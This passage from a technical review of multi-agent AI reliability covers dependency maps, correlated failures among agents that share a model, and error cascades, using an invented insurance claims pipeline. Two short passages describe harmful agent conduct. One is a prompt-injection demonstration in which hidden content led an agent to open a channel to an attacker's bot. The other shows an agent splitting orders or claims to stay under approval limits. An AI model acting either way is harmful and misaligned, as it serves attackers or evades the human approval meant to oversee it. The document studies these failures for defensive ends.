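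The simulation confirms little more than that the program follows the rule. Narayanan and Nagaraj ran no language model, and they chose the failure by hand. Since the rule blocks descendants by definition, the result could not have come out differently. It provides no evidence that an error would actually have spread to all six agents, or that stopping all six would be worth the disruption. The rule also ignores how narrow a failure is. If the insurer's retrieval tool failed its tests only on boat policies, the rule would still stop payments for burst pipes.

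The framework ends in a composite score. Every agent has an inherent risk score based on the damage it could do, its autonomy and its tools, and failures upstream add penalties:

composite score = inherent risk + 15 × (number of failed ancestors) + 5 × (number of blocked ancestors)

The report formatter has an inherent risk of 4.8. One failed ancestor and two blocked ones raise its composite score to 4.8 + 15 + 10 = 29.8. The agent that reports on capital scores slightly less, at 29.0, although it is far more consequential and has no problem upstream. Because the score adds the harm an agent could do to the doubt about its inputs, it does not distinguish agents that are allowed to run from blocked ones. The validated credit engine scores 33.8, while a blocked agent that calculates exposure to trading partners scores 33.2.

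Narayanan and Nagaraj do not use the score to decide which agents to block, for a related reason. If a penalty of 15 points were enough to block an agent, three blocked ancestors would have the same effect as one failed ancestor, and the choice of penalties would determine which agents stop. They still use the score to measure how deeply an agent is involved in a failure. But a list of the blocked agents, with the path from the failure to each, is more useful to the people responsible and requires only the graph.

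The framework has a more serious gap for multi-model deployments: it stores the base model as a detail of each agent rather than as a node, so two agents that share a model have no connection through it. Suppose the reviewer fails the insurer's test on handwritten pages. The rule blocks the approver and the payment tool, but the extractor keeps its validated status, even though it runs on the same model, Model A. If the extractor also supplies dates to the fraud team, the team will keep using them. If Model A were a node, the insurer could mark it as failed, and the same rule would block the extractor, the reviewer and everything that depends on either.

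### Recording what a component may do

The map needs to show what each component has permission to do, because an arrow from the reviewer to the payment tool does not show that the tool can send money that the insurer may never recover.

Software teams already keep a software bill of materials, an inventory of the packages in a program, so that they can find out whether it uses one with a known flaw. Versions for AI and machine learning describe models and the data behind them. In the preprint *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out that none of these inventories properly covers what an agent is allowed to do. A list of packages might show that an agent includes a web browser, but not whether it can send an email without approval.

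Their format adds this information in fields for an agent's autonomy, its tools and their permissions, what it stores in memory and for how long, what its credentials give access to, and which actions need approval. Other fields cover its communication with other agents and the logs it keeps. For packages and training data, the record refers to the existing inventories instead of copying them.

In the claims pipeline, such a record would show that the payment step can send money, that a person must approve payments above $5,000, and that the step's login can also read customers' policies. Software can compare two versions of the record and detect a higher approval limit, which would not appear in an inventory of models and packages.

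Dutta and Moharir compared four kinds of inventory on 16 features, giving one point for full coverage and half a point for partial coverage. The software inventory scored 1, the AI version 1.5, the machine-learning version 2, and AgentRiskBOM 14. The choice of features explains most of the difference. Thirteen of them cover things like prompts, tool permissions and approval steps, and on these AgentRiskBOM gets full marks and the older formats get none. On the other three (software dependencies, model details and the origin of datasets), AgentRiskBOM scores 1 out of 3. The comparison establishes that the older formats have no place for the information in those 13 features, but the totals don't measure how much better one inventory is than another.

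The same problem affects a test on 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. Dutta and Moharir wrote a record for each agent. For 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as leaked memory and misused credentials, they checked whether each kind of inventory had the fields a reviewer would need to notice that the risk applied. Their format, AgentRiskBOM, made 100% of the applicable categories visible, compared with 10.5% for a software inventory and 20.9% for an AI inventory. But Dutta and Moharir had also defined the categories and chosen the fields each one required, and they did not run live attacks. A list of real incidents compiled by somebody else would have been a harder test.

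Dutta and Moharir also made 33 artificial changes to the records, such as removing an approval step or switching off logging, and their software detected every one. This is useful, but each change altered a field that the software was comparing. If an engineer gives the payment tool a broader login and forgets to update the record, the software cannot detect the change. They acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations.

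The format also includes a risk score. When Dutta and Moharir scored the agents with a second formula, the two rankings were fairly similar (rank correlation 0.73), but the labels, such as "moderate" or "high", matched only 46% of the time. They recommend using the score to decide which agents to review first, not to certify agents.

### Arrows that cross the boundary

So far the map has covered components that the insurer chose and connected itself. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance by the rules that interacting agents share, and the tier determines how much of the map an organisation can draw.

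| Tier | Who governs the agents | What the insurer can see | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs all of them | All the agents, their settings and their logs | The insurer |
| Federated | Several organisations, under rules they have all accepted | Its own agents, and whatever the rules oblige the others to disclose | Each organisation for its own agents; the shared framework for what passes between them |
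| Open | No common authority | Its own agents, and what outsiders choose to reveal | The insurer for its own agents; beyond them, only collective efforts such as shared standards |

A company usually has connections in more than one tier, so it makes sense to label each arrow separately. The arrow from the extractor to Model B falls under singular governance. If a broker's agent submits claims under a contract with the insurer, that arrow is federated. A customer's personal AI assistant that fills in the claim form creates an arrow from the open environment. Reid and colleagues also count a division or team as an organisation if it has its own authority, so a large insurer may have federated arrows internally.

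They caution that a system built for human customers is easy to place in the wrong tier. When a customer starts using an AI assistant, the insurer's pipeline gains an agent that the insurer does not govern and that may not identify itself. In the invented example, the customer wrote 12 June on the form herself. But an assistant could have read the plumber's note, missed the handwritten date and entered 12 June for her. If the assistant also ran on Model A, the same weakness could have produced the false date and prevented both extraction and review from catching it.

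The insurer's ability to discover such a shared model depends on the tier. Within one organisation, an audit can establish which agents use which base model. Between organisations with a common framework, the insurer will know only if the agreement requires disclosure. Reid and colleagues conclude that in an open environment, no organisation can observe how many agents depend on the same models. To trace a fault across organisations, the participants must join their separate logs, which requires tamper-evident records and a common way to identify agents.

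Singular governance gives the insurer only partial control over Model A. If an outside vendor runs the model, Reid and colleagues treat the insurer and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent. The insurer decides whether to use the agent and what it may do, but it cannot inspect the model's training or fix how it reads handwriting.

### Business services and shared providers

A company can know every component of its claims pipeline and still not know what else would stop working if the provider of Model A had an outage. British financial regulators require firms to identify their important business services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and map the resources each service depends on. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that AI components are often missing from these maps because they arrive inside a purchased product or because a project team connects them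 without telling anyone. The staff who check a model for accuracy and fairness also seldom share a register with the staff who plan for outages.

Shelby therefore proposes a register of AI dependencies, arranged by business service. For each component, the firm asks how much the service needs it and what the firm could do without it. The firm might switch to another model in reasonable time, or fall back on manual work or a simple set of rules. If it can do neither, losing the component means losing the service. Shelby counts a manual fallback only if the people still work there, know how to do the job and practise it often enough.

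A short register for the insurer might look like this:

| Business service | AI component | Who provides the model | What the insurer would do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling household claims | Extractor and reviewer | Provider of Model A | Claims handlers read the files |
| Answering customers' questions | Chat assistant | Provider of Model A | The contact centre takes the calls |
| Checking new applications | Document reader in purchased software | Provider of Model A, through the software company | Claims handlers read the applications |

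If the provider has an outage, all three services lose their AI at once, and two of the three fallbacks rely on the same claims handlers. The insurer might have enough handlers to cover claims or applications but not both, even though each row looks manageable by itself. Fallbacks therefore belong on the map as components, with arrows to the services that would need them.

Shelby gives a similar example, in which one provider supplies a firm's customer-service assistant, several internal tools and document analysis for new customers. The provider may be critical to the firm even if none of these uses is critical by itself. Assessing one model at a time would miss this. The example is illustrative, and Shelby does not report a trial of the method at a real firm.

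Drawing the provider as a node on the dependency map, with arrows to all of its models, lets the insurer separate faults that start in a model from faults that start with its provider. Model A's trouble with handwriting affects whatever runs on Model A, whereas an outage could stop every model the provider hosts. Replacing the reviewer with a different model from the same provider may reduce the handwriting problem, but one outage can still stop both extraction and review. The insurer also has to ask its suppliers which models they use. Otherwise the map would miss the purchased document reader's link to the provider and show the provider behind two services instead of three.

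If many insurers depend on the same provider and it fails in the week after a storm, they will all need temporary claims handlers at once. No firm can map this risk alone because, as Shelby notes, it cannot see how far its competitors share its dependencies. Shelby looks to regulators to fill the gap. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the financial system, and the financial regulators then scrutinise that supplier.

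### Where maps fail

Loops make a map harder to read. If the reviewer can return a proposal to Model B for correction, each is both an ancestor and a descendant of the other, and the graph no longer shows which of them an error came from. Narayanan and Nagaraj deal with this by drawing a separate copy of each component for every round and setting a maximum number of rounds. With a limit of three, the map would contain three copies of Model B and three of the reviewer, alternating. This works for loops that the designers know about. But if the reviewer leaves notes in a shared memory and Model B consults them when it assesses later claims, the map will show the resulting loop only if somebody has drawn the memory as a component.

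Other arrows do not exist until the system runs. An agent that may look for tools in a public directory can acquire a new supplier in the middle of a task. Reid and colleagues recount a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs hid instructions in content that an agent processed. The agent then set up a new chat connection and began to accept messages from a bot the attacker controlled. A map drawn at the design stage would not have shown that arrow. A list of permitted tools and connections limits the problem, because the map can then show every arrow that is allowed, though not which ones the agent uses. Narayanan and Nagaraj want a record of every tool an agent calls, which would help show which arrows it used. Comparing that record with the map would reveal arrows missing from the map.

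People can also start using an output without telling its owner. An analyst in the insurer's finance department might copy Model B's proposals into a spreadsheet every Friday to forecast next month's payments. Scanning configuration files won't uncover this dependency, because the spreadsheet doesn't have one. If the claims team then changes the format of the proposals, the forecast may go wrong without anyone noticing. Records of who has opened the data can reveal such users inside the company, but there may be no complete record of users outside it. Reid and colleagues describe popular tool servers whose operators do not know which agents will connect, and whose users have no relationship with one another. If an attacker tampers with a tool on such a server, nobody has a list of the agents to warn.

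A map can also become outdated when a model changes but its connections stay the same. Shelby notes that a model behind an external interface may change version without notice. Under the scheme of Narayanan and Nagaraj, software queries the provider for the current version hourly for the riskiest agents, daily for the middle group and weekly for the rest. After a change, the agent stops until it has passed its tests again. A weekly check can leave an agent running on an untested model for almost seven days. For the insurer, a new version of Model A would suspend both the extractor and the reviewer, so the claims handlers would have to take over until the tests were finished. The check also relies on the provider to report a new version whenever the model changes. If the provider alters Model A but keeps the old version name, the insurer can detect the change only from the model's behaviour,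 for instance by giving it the same old claim files every morning and comparing the answers.

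## Models that fail together

The usual way to estimate a system's reliability is to multiply the reliabilities of its parts. This is correct only if the parts fail independently, so it matters how often two components fail on the same task.

### What multiplication assumes

Suppose a job passes through four components, each of which succeeds on 75% of tasks, and the job succeeds only if all four do. If the components are independent, meaning that the results of some on a task give no information about the results of the others, the job's chance of success is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.316. If they aren't independent, the chance that components A and B both succeed is the chance that A succeeds times the chance that B succeeds on the tasks where A did, which can differ from B's overall rate of 75%.

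If nobody knows how the failures are related, the same four success rates are consistent with a system success rate anywhere from 0 to 0.75. Each component fails on 25 out of 100 tasks. If all four fail on the same 25, the system succeeds on the other 75. If each fails on a different 25, some component fails on every task and the system never succeeds.

These limits are an example of the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For *m* components with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₘ:

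max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ − (*m* − 1)) ≤ chance that all succeed ≤ smallest *p*

The upper bound holds because the job cannot succeed on more tasks than its least reliable component does. The lower bound comes from adding up the failures. A component with success rate *p* fails on 1 − *p* of the tasks, so the failure rates add up to *m* − (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ). The share of tasks with at least one failure is at most this sum, and equals it when no two components fail on the same task. Subtracting the sum from 1 gives the lower bound, or 0 if the result is negative. For four components at 0.95, the bounds are 0.80 and 0.95.

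In a chain like this, overlapping failures spoil fewer tasks, so multiplying the components' success rates makes the system look less reliable than it is. Multiplying is dangerous when one component is there to catch another's mistakes, because overlapping failures then make the system less reliable than it looks.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of errors. But suppose instead that 90% of the errors missed by at least one reviewer are missed by both. Call the share of all errors that both miss *x*. The share that at least one misses is 5% + 5% − *x*, because adding the two rates counts the shared misses twice. So *x* = 0.9 × (10% − *x*), which gives *x* ≈ 4.7%. Adding the second reviewer reduces the missed errors only from 5% to 4.7%, which is about 19 times the 0.25% expected if the misses were independent.

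### A test with 18,000 missions

The 90% overlap comes from an experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers. Pairs of agents worked on small retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit, and the first agent handed its work to the second. Ordinary program code, not a language model, checked each agent's output against a "contract", a list of conditions the output had to meet. The researchers preregistered the main test, committing to hypotheses, sample sizes and a method of analysis before they collected the data.

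The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same vendor, or Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each pairing completed 6,000 missions.

| Second agent | Both failed | Only the first failed | Only the second failed | Neither failed | Overlap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 73.6% | 131 |
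| Different vendor | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 79.4% | 107 |

The overlap is the number of missions on which both agents failed, divided by the number on which at least one did. The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It equals 1 if the agents fail independently.

In the same-model pair, the agents failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of missions. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. For a chain, which needs both agents to succeed, assuming independence is too pessimistic. Multiplying the success rates predicts that both succeed on 38.1% of missions, but they did so on 59.7%. The preprint describes the multiplied figure for a chain as unsafe in one of its hypotheses, but its own proof shows that the figure is too cautious.

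Using a different model reduced the odds ratio significantly. Choosing that model from a different vendor brought no further significant reduction, so the team did not see the steady decline it had predicted. In two other layouts, which the team treats as secondary evidence, a different model also helped, and a different vendor had no consistent effect. But each condition used only one substitute model, which is too few to conclude that a second vendor never helps.

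In the main test, some joint failures may be errors that the first agent passed on. The other layouts avoid this because the agents received each task separately and never saw one another's work. In one of these layouts, two of the three workers ran Mistral Small in every condition. Their overlap was 83% to 85% and did not change significantly when the third worker's model changed, so changes in the tasks or the computing service are unlikely to explain the main result.

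Sharing a model does not explain all of the overlap either. In the three-worker layout, a worker running Mistral Small and one running Gemma still had an overlap of about 64%. Some tasks are probably hard for most models, whoever built them.

The overlap may also be smaller between agents that rarely fail. In another run, the first agent used the stronger model Grok 4.5 and failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions. The second agent failed on all of those and on 80 others, so the overlap was 29%. With that overlap, the two invented reviewers would still both miss about 2.3% of errors, nine times the rate if they failed independently. A similar run with a model from Meta gave little evidence because about two thirds of its missions produced no usable response.

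Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The main test used mid-sized open models on six kinds of task. The substitutes differed from Mistral Small in ability as well as origin. The same people wrote the contracts and the code that checked them. The 90% figure is still good evidence that two instances of a model can be far from independent, but because of these limits an insurer shouldn't use it in its own calculations.

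### How a statistic can reverse a ranking

In the table, the different-vendor pair looks more dependent than the pair of different models from the same vendor when measured by overlap, but slightly less dependent when measured by the odds ratio. The difference in odds ratios is not statistically significant.

This is because Ministral failed more often than its partner, on 50.8% of missions against 39.3%. If every partner failure had coincided with one of Ministral's, the overlap would have reached its maximum of 39.3 ÷ 50.8, or 77%. The actual overlap, 73.6%, is close to that. Gemma and its partner failed at nearly the same rate, so their maximum was 97%. The overlap therefore depends on both how often each agent fails and how closely their failures coincide. The ordinary correlation coefficient has the same weakness, and so does Kendall's tau, which the team had preregistered.

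The odds ratio has no such ceiling, but the team discloses in the preprint that it made this the main measure for comparing the pairs only after seeing the data. The preregistered measure also showed significantly less dependence in the different-vendor pair than in the same-model pair. The odds ratio also has problems when failures are rare. In the Grok run, the first agent never failed alone, so the formula would have divided by zero if the team had not added 0.5 to every count. The resulting odds ratio was higher than the one for two instances of the same model, but Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against comparing these ratios. To decide whether a reviewer is worth having, the insurer needs a simpler number, the share of errors that both components miss.

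### A floor that does not assume independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues also propose a way to certify a minimum reliability for a chain without assuming anything about how its failures are related. They tried it on four workers that all ran Mistral Small on 717 missions. The method has four steps:

1. Record which workers passed on each mission. Four workers can produce 2⁴ = 16 patterns of passes and failures.
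2. Count how often each worker passed and how often each pair passed together. This gives 4 + 6 = 10 rates.
3. Put a margin of error around each rate, wide enough for all ten to hold at once with 95% confidence.
4. Among all the ways to assign probabilities to the 16 patterns that fit these margins, find the one in which all four workers pass least often. That lowest probability is the certified floor.

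The last step is a linear program, a type of search that standard software can solve exactly. With ten rates, the floor was 0.2455. Adding the four rates at which three workers passed together required no new missions and raised the floor to 0.4116, because the extra rates ruled out many of the worst combinations.

All four workers passed on 53.3% of missions. Most of the remaining gap comes from the margins of error, which more missions would narrow. If the team knew all 14 rates exactly, the chance that all four pass would lie between 52.7% and 53.4%.

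The floor was not really needed in this experiment, because all the workers had run on the same missions and a standard 95% lower bound on the observed rate is about 0.50. The method is more useful when a team has tested components in pairs or threes but never all together. It suits small systems, because every added component doubles the number of patterns. A floor applies only to the tasks, model versions and layout that the team tested. It also requires a sample size chosen in advance, though the preprint offers a separate test for teams that check results continuously.

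### Why more data may not help

A common alternative is to fit a statistical model of the dependence, such as a Gaussian copula, which describes all the relations between components through correlations. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case in which this fails. Three components each pass 60% of the time, and each pair passes together 46.5% of the time. At least two different situations fit those rates:

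| Result in 10,000 missions | Gaussian copula | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 3,921 | 3,305 |
| Exactly two pass | 2,193 | 4,043 |
| Exactly one passes | 1,850 | 0 |
| None pass | 2,036 | 2,652 |

A team that records only the individual and pair rates cannot tell the copula from the alternative. If the alternative is true and the team fits the copula, it will estimate that all three pass 39.2% of the time, when the true rate is 33.0%. Recording more missions narrows the confidence interval around the estimate but doesn't change the gap of 6.2 percentage points, which comes from choosing the wrong model.

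In simulations of the alternative, the copula's supposed 95% lower bound held, meaning it was at or below the truth, in 36% of trials with 250 missions and 1% of trials with 2,000. When the copula was the right model, its bound held in 94% to 96% of trials. The linear program's lower bound held in every trial of both kinds. The team would benefit from a different kind of data, a count of how often all three components pass together.

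### Other measurements of shared errors

Components can fail together even when they use different methods. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) combined two older kinds of machine learning to rate the severity of suspicious network traffic. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, and a nearest-neighbour method copies the labels of the most similar past cases. On 82,332 records, the two were wrong 19.3% and 19.7% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3.8% of records, but both were wrong on 13.4%, 3.53 times as many. The two models had learned from the same data and used the same features. On hospital readmissions, joint errors were only 1.30 times as common as they would be if errors were independent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

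Such errors are a problem for any system that calls in a person when its models disagree. In the network test, 57% of all errors occurred where the two methods agreed, as did 91% of dangerous errors, which rated a threat too low. The second figure is high partly because the system had already resolved disagreements in favour of the more severe rating, which removed most of the dangerous errors from those cases. The paper's numbers imply that the share was about 41% before that rule took effect.

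Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 language models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low standard, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure is still useful for the claims pipeline, because if the extractor and the reviewer read the same wrong date, their agreement looks like confirmation and there is no conflict to alert anyone.

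More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by about two percentage points in the first dataset and seven in the second, so the vendor may matter a little in ways that the missions with Ministral and Gemma could not detect. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which a dependency map based on vendors' names would show as separate, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

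Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

According to the preprint, the correlation between human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3, a range that comes from other research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even so, asking all three models provides much less information than three independent opinions would.

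Shared mistakes on easy tasks help distinguish a shared weakness from a hard task. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that agreement on correct answers is weak evidence of dependence, because most questions have only one correct answer. Several models making the same mistake on questions that are usually easy is much stronger evidence. For the insurer, identical misreadings of a clearly printed date would suggest a shared weakness more strongly than identical misreadings of a smudged one.

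### The risk that more agents cannot dilute

A monoculture is a group of agents that all rely on the same model or very similar ones. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a failure in a monoculture can look like corroboration, because every agent reaches the same wrong conclusion and none raises an alarm. It suggests treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or unfamiliar cases as a possible warning sign.

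Monocultures can also extend across organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Part of the difference is legitimate, since some applicants are a poor fit, but an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way has little chance of an interview elsewhere.

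Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, work out what a shared model does to the risk of a large fleet of agents. They split each agent's harm into a shared part and a part of its own. With probability *p*, a weakness in the shared model strikes and costs an average of *M* per agent. The agents' own losses are independent and average μ. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent, at confidence level τ, approaches:

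μ + *M* × *p* / (1 − τ)

The formula applies when *p* is no greater than 1 − τ. It does not include the number of agents, so adding agents cannot reduce the risk below this floor.

In an invented example, the agents' own losses average 20 dollars per agent a month, and a shared weakness adds a loss of 1,000 dollars per agent in 1% of months. The average loss is therefore 30 dollars per agent. The expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of months, is 220 dollars per agent, because one in five of those months includes the shared weakness and costs 1,020 dollars, while the others cost about 20. Without the shared weakness, the expected shortfall would fall towards 20 dollars as the fleet grew, because the agents' good and bad months would cancel out.

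The conclusion depends on the assumptions that the shared weakness keeps affecting the average agent however large the fleet becomes, and that all other losses are independent with finite variance. Unsurprisingly, averaging cannot remove a shared shock once the model includes one. The theorem also gives the size of what remains, but Nagaraj and Lee describe their numerical parameters as illustrative, and nobody has calibrated the model to real deployments.

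By the same arithmetic, adding a second model can reduce the most extreme losses without reducing the average. Suppose half the agents move to a model with an equally likely but independent weakness. Losses from shared weaknesses then occur about twice as often but are usually half as large. The average loss stays at 30 dollars, and the expected shortfall over the worst 5% of months stays at 220 dollars. Over the worst 1% of months, the expected shortfall falls from 1,020 dollars to 525.

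Nagaraj and Lee also prove that losses can rise together even when no two agents share a model, if the agents follow one another's behaviour more closely under stress. According to the paper, no experiment has yet tested the conjecture that AI agents do this.

### When a different model helps

A second model whose failures are less correlated with the first's can still let more errors through. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the second Mistral Small with Ministral, the odds ratio fell sharply, but joint failures rose from 2,177 to 2,289 because Ministral was less capable. Using Gemma instead reduced joint failures from 2,177 (36.3% of missions) to 1,987 (33.1%), a small improvement for anyone who expected a second model to catch most of the errors.

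McDonnell and colleagues found that the same substitution can help on one task and hurt on another. In a system that paired a random forest with a nearest-neighbour method, they replaced the latter with a support vector machine, which sorts cases by drawing boundaries between categories. On network traffic, the correlation between the two components' errors fell from 0.61 to 0.52, and dangerous errors fell by 0.64 percentage points. But the components disagreed on 23% of cases instead of 14%, and exact accuracy dropped from 79% to 73%. On hospital readmissions, the support vector machine made many of the same mistakes as the random forest despite its different design. The correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.70, and dangerous errors increased by 3.1 percentage points.

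An insurer that wants a new reviewer should therefore test the candidates on the files that Model A gets wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 files Model A misreads 100 dates, and that a person reads a file whenever the reviewer finds a different date. Suppose also that when both models misread a date, they find the same wrong one. The insurer compares two candidates, Model C and Model D:

| Reviewer | Dates it misreads | Of these, also misread by Model A | Wrong dates that get through | Files a person must read |
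|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80 | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Model D | 150 | 40 | 40 | 170 |

Model C is more accurate by itself, but Model D lets 30 fewer wrong dates through. With Model D, people have to read 130 more files, most of which Model A had read correctly. Model D is the better choice if a wrong date that gets through costs the insurer more than having people read about four files. A second model also requires another contract, another set of prompts and another update schedule.

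## How errors pass from one component to the next

Two components can make the same mistake separately because they share a weakness, or one can pass its mistake to the next. In the hypothetical claims pipeline, the extractor missed the plumber's handwritten date of 4 June and passed on the customer's false date of 12 June.

Model B received a single date, with no indication that a page in the file contradicted it. It therefore gave the date as a reason to pay, because cover had begun on 10 June, and the reviewer confirmed the $4,200 payment.

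Suppose the pipeline then stores 12 June in the customer's claims history. In July she claims another 6,500 dollars for a floor that the leak ruined. This is above the approval limit, so the new file goes to the human approver, the only check that does not rely on Model A. The plumber's note is in the first file, so the approver sees only the insurer's own record, which gives 12 June and shows that the insurer has already paid for the pipe. The approver accepts the stored date and agrees to pay, which brings the loss to 10,700 dollars.

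The error was easiest to catch at the first handover. If the extractor had been required to list every date in the file and flag any page it could not read, a claims handler could have resolved the error in a minute. Once the insurer has paid, it has to recover money from a customer. If the wrong date has also been stored, the insurer must find every record and decision that used it, which is much easier if the source of each stored value is recorded.

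### Six failure modes and how to test for them

The misread date is an example of a cascading reliability failure, the first of the six failure modes that Reid and colleagues describe in their 2025 report. The report covers systems that one organisation controls. Its examples are invented because, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge, there is little data on real failures of this kind.

Errors cascade because a language model can do well at a hard task and then fail at an easier one, and the agent that receives the result usually treats it as valid. In one example, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K. Other agents then order materials, book overtime and reserve trucks for ten times the real demand. To test for this, Reid and colleagues propose planting the wrong number in an isolated copy of the system, adding up the downstream costs, and timing how long a manager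 takes to trace the error to its source.

In a communication failure, the receiving agent may misinterpret a correct message. For example, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to set off a wider failure. A second agent interprets this as normal service and announces that power is back, and the surge in demand overloads the substation. Testers can reword or shorten such messages to see whether the outcome changes, and count how often an agent requests clarification of an ambiguous term. Reading the logs is not enough, because the failure may be that an agent didn't send a message it should have sent.

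Agents that share a model can fail together, which is called monoculture collapse. Testers check for it by giving every agent the same unfamiliar cases and looking for identical, confident errors. Conformity bias can produce errors that look the same, but it arises during the conversation. One agent makes a confident claim, a second agrees, and their agreement increases the pressure on a third. To measure this, a tester can ask an agent a question alone, repeat it alongside made-up wrong answers attributed to its peers, and count how often the agent abandons a correct answer. The insurer could apply this test to its reviewer by running it on the same files with and without Model B's proposal.

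In the fifth mode, deficient theory of mind, an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or will do. For example, a stock agent sees a forecast of high demand for old games consoles and orders a large quantity. A pricing agent sees the same forecast and raises the price by 250%, so nobody buys the consoles. The test for this mode is to have each agent predict what the others will do next, and then to compare the predictions with what happens.

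Mixed motives arise when agents have conflicting targets. For example, one agent has to keep goods in stock and another has to limit the cash tied up in inventory. When the second requires approval for orders above 10,000 dollars, the first splits its orders into purchases of 9,999 dollars. Both meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. Because the agents adapt to each other, the test has to simulate months of trading and compare how well the agents meet their targets with the company's profit. An agent could split claims in the same way to stay under the insurer's 5,000-dollar limit if its target is the number of claims it settles without help.

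### Validity and staged testing

Any of these tests can produce an accurate number that supports the wrong conclusion. Reid and colleagues therefore ask whether a test is valid, meaning whether it measures what it should and justifies the use that people make of it. They distinguish five kinds of validity, which the insurer's tests could lack in these ways:

| Validity | Question | How the insurer's test could fall short |
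|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | All the test files are typed |
| Criterion | Does the result match a trusted standard or a real outcome? | The reviewer's score on planted errors does not predict what auditors find later |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended quality? | The insurer counts how often the reviewer agrees with Model B and calls this accuracy |
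| External | Does the result hold in other conditions? | The approver catches errors in a quiet week but not in the week after a storm |
| Consequential | What follows if people rely on a wrong result? | The insurer raises the approval limit because of a test that left out handwriting |

No single test is strong on all five, so Reid and colleagues recommend four stages that expose the organisation to gradually more harm. The insurer might start with simplified simulations in which the agents settle made-up claims. It could then replay last year's files in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system that cannot send money. Next, it might run a pilot that covers real claims under 500 dollars in one region, with a person checking each one. The last stage is full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the insurer should find out why before it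 continues. Pilot results can also mislead, because the extra supervision may hide problems that appear once it ends.

Simulations need many repetitions because agents can behave differently under identical conditions. To allow for differences between simulation and reality, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of five, a simulated failure rate of 0.4% becomes an estimate of 2%. The factor gives no protection against a failure that the simulation cannot produce, such as misread handwriting in a simulation made from typed files, because the observed rate is zero and multiplying it still gives zero. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend provoking the problem deliberately.

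### A study of 150 incidents

Fault injection means planting a fault on purpose and measuring its effects. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) combine it with a study of 150 real incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. They took 97 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. Each incident had to have a documented root cause and to have affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. Paul and Nandy excluded incidents with outside causes, such as cloud outages, unless the system's design had worsened the effects.

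Two researchers separately recorded where each fault began, how it spread, and how and when someone noticed it. They then grouped the incidents into 23 failure modes in five categories:

| Where the fault began | Incidents | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | The search index no longer matches the current data or model |
| Generation | 31 | The model invents content when its input contains irrelevant material |
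| Tools | 29 | One slow tool holds up the rest of the system |
| Orchestration | 28 | The system retries or loops without end |
| Integration | 24 | Data changes type as it passes between components |

In one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, but the system kept encoding users' queries with the old one. The average similarity between queries and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search tool still returned its usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. Paul and Nandy classify 51% of the incidents as silent in this way. People took an average of 4.2 days to detect silent failures and 12 minutes to detect crashes.

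The sample cannot include failures that nobody noticed, so the true share of silent failures is probably higher. The open-source incidents come disproportionately from two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and the company reports come from a few organisations. Nobody knows how many systems ran without incident, so the percentages cannot be read as the chance that a deployment will fail. The two researchers agreed closely (0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences.

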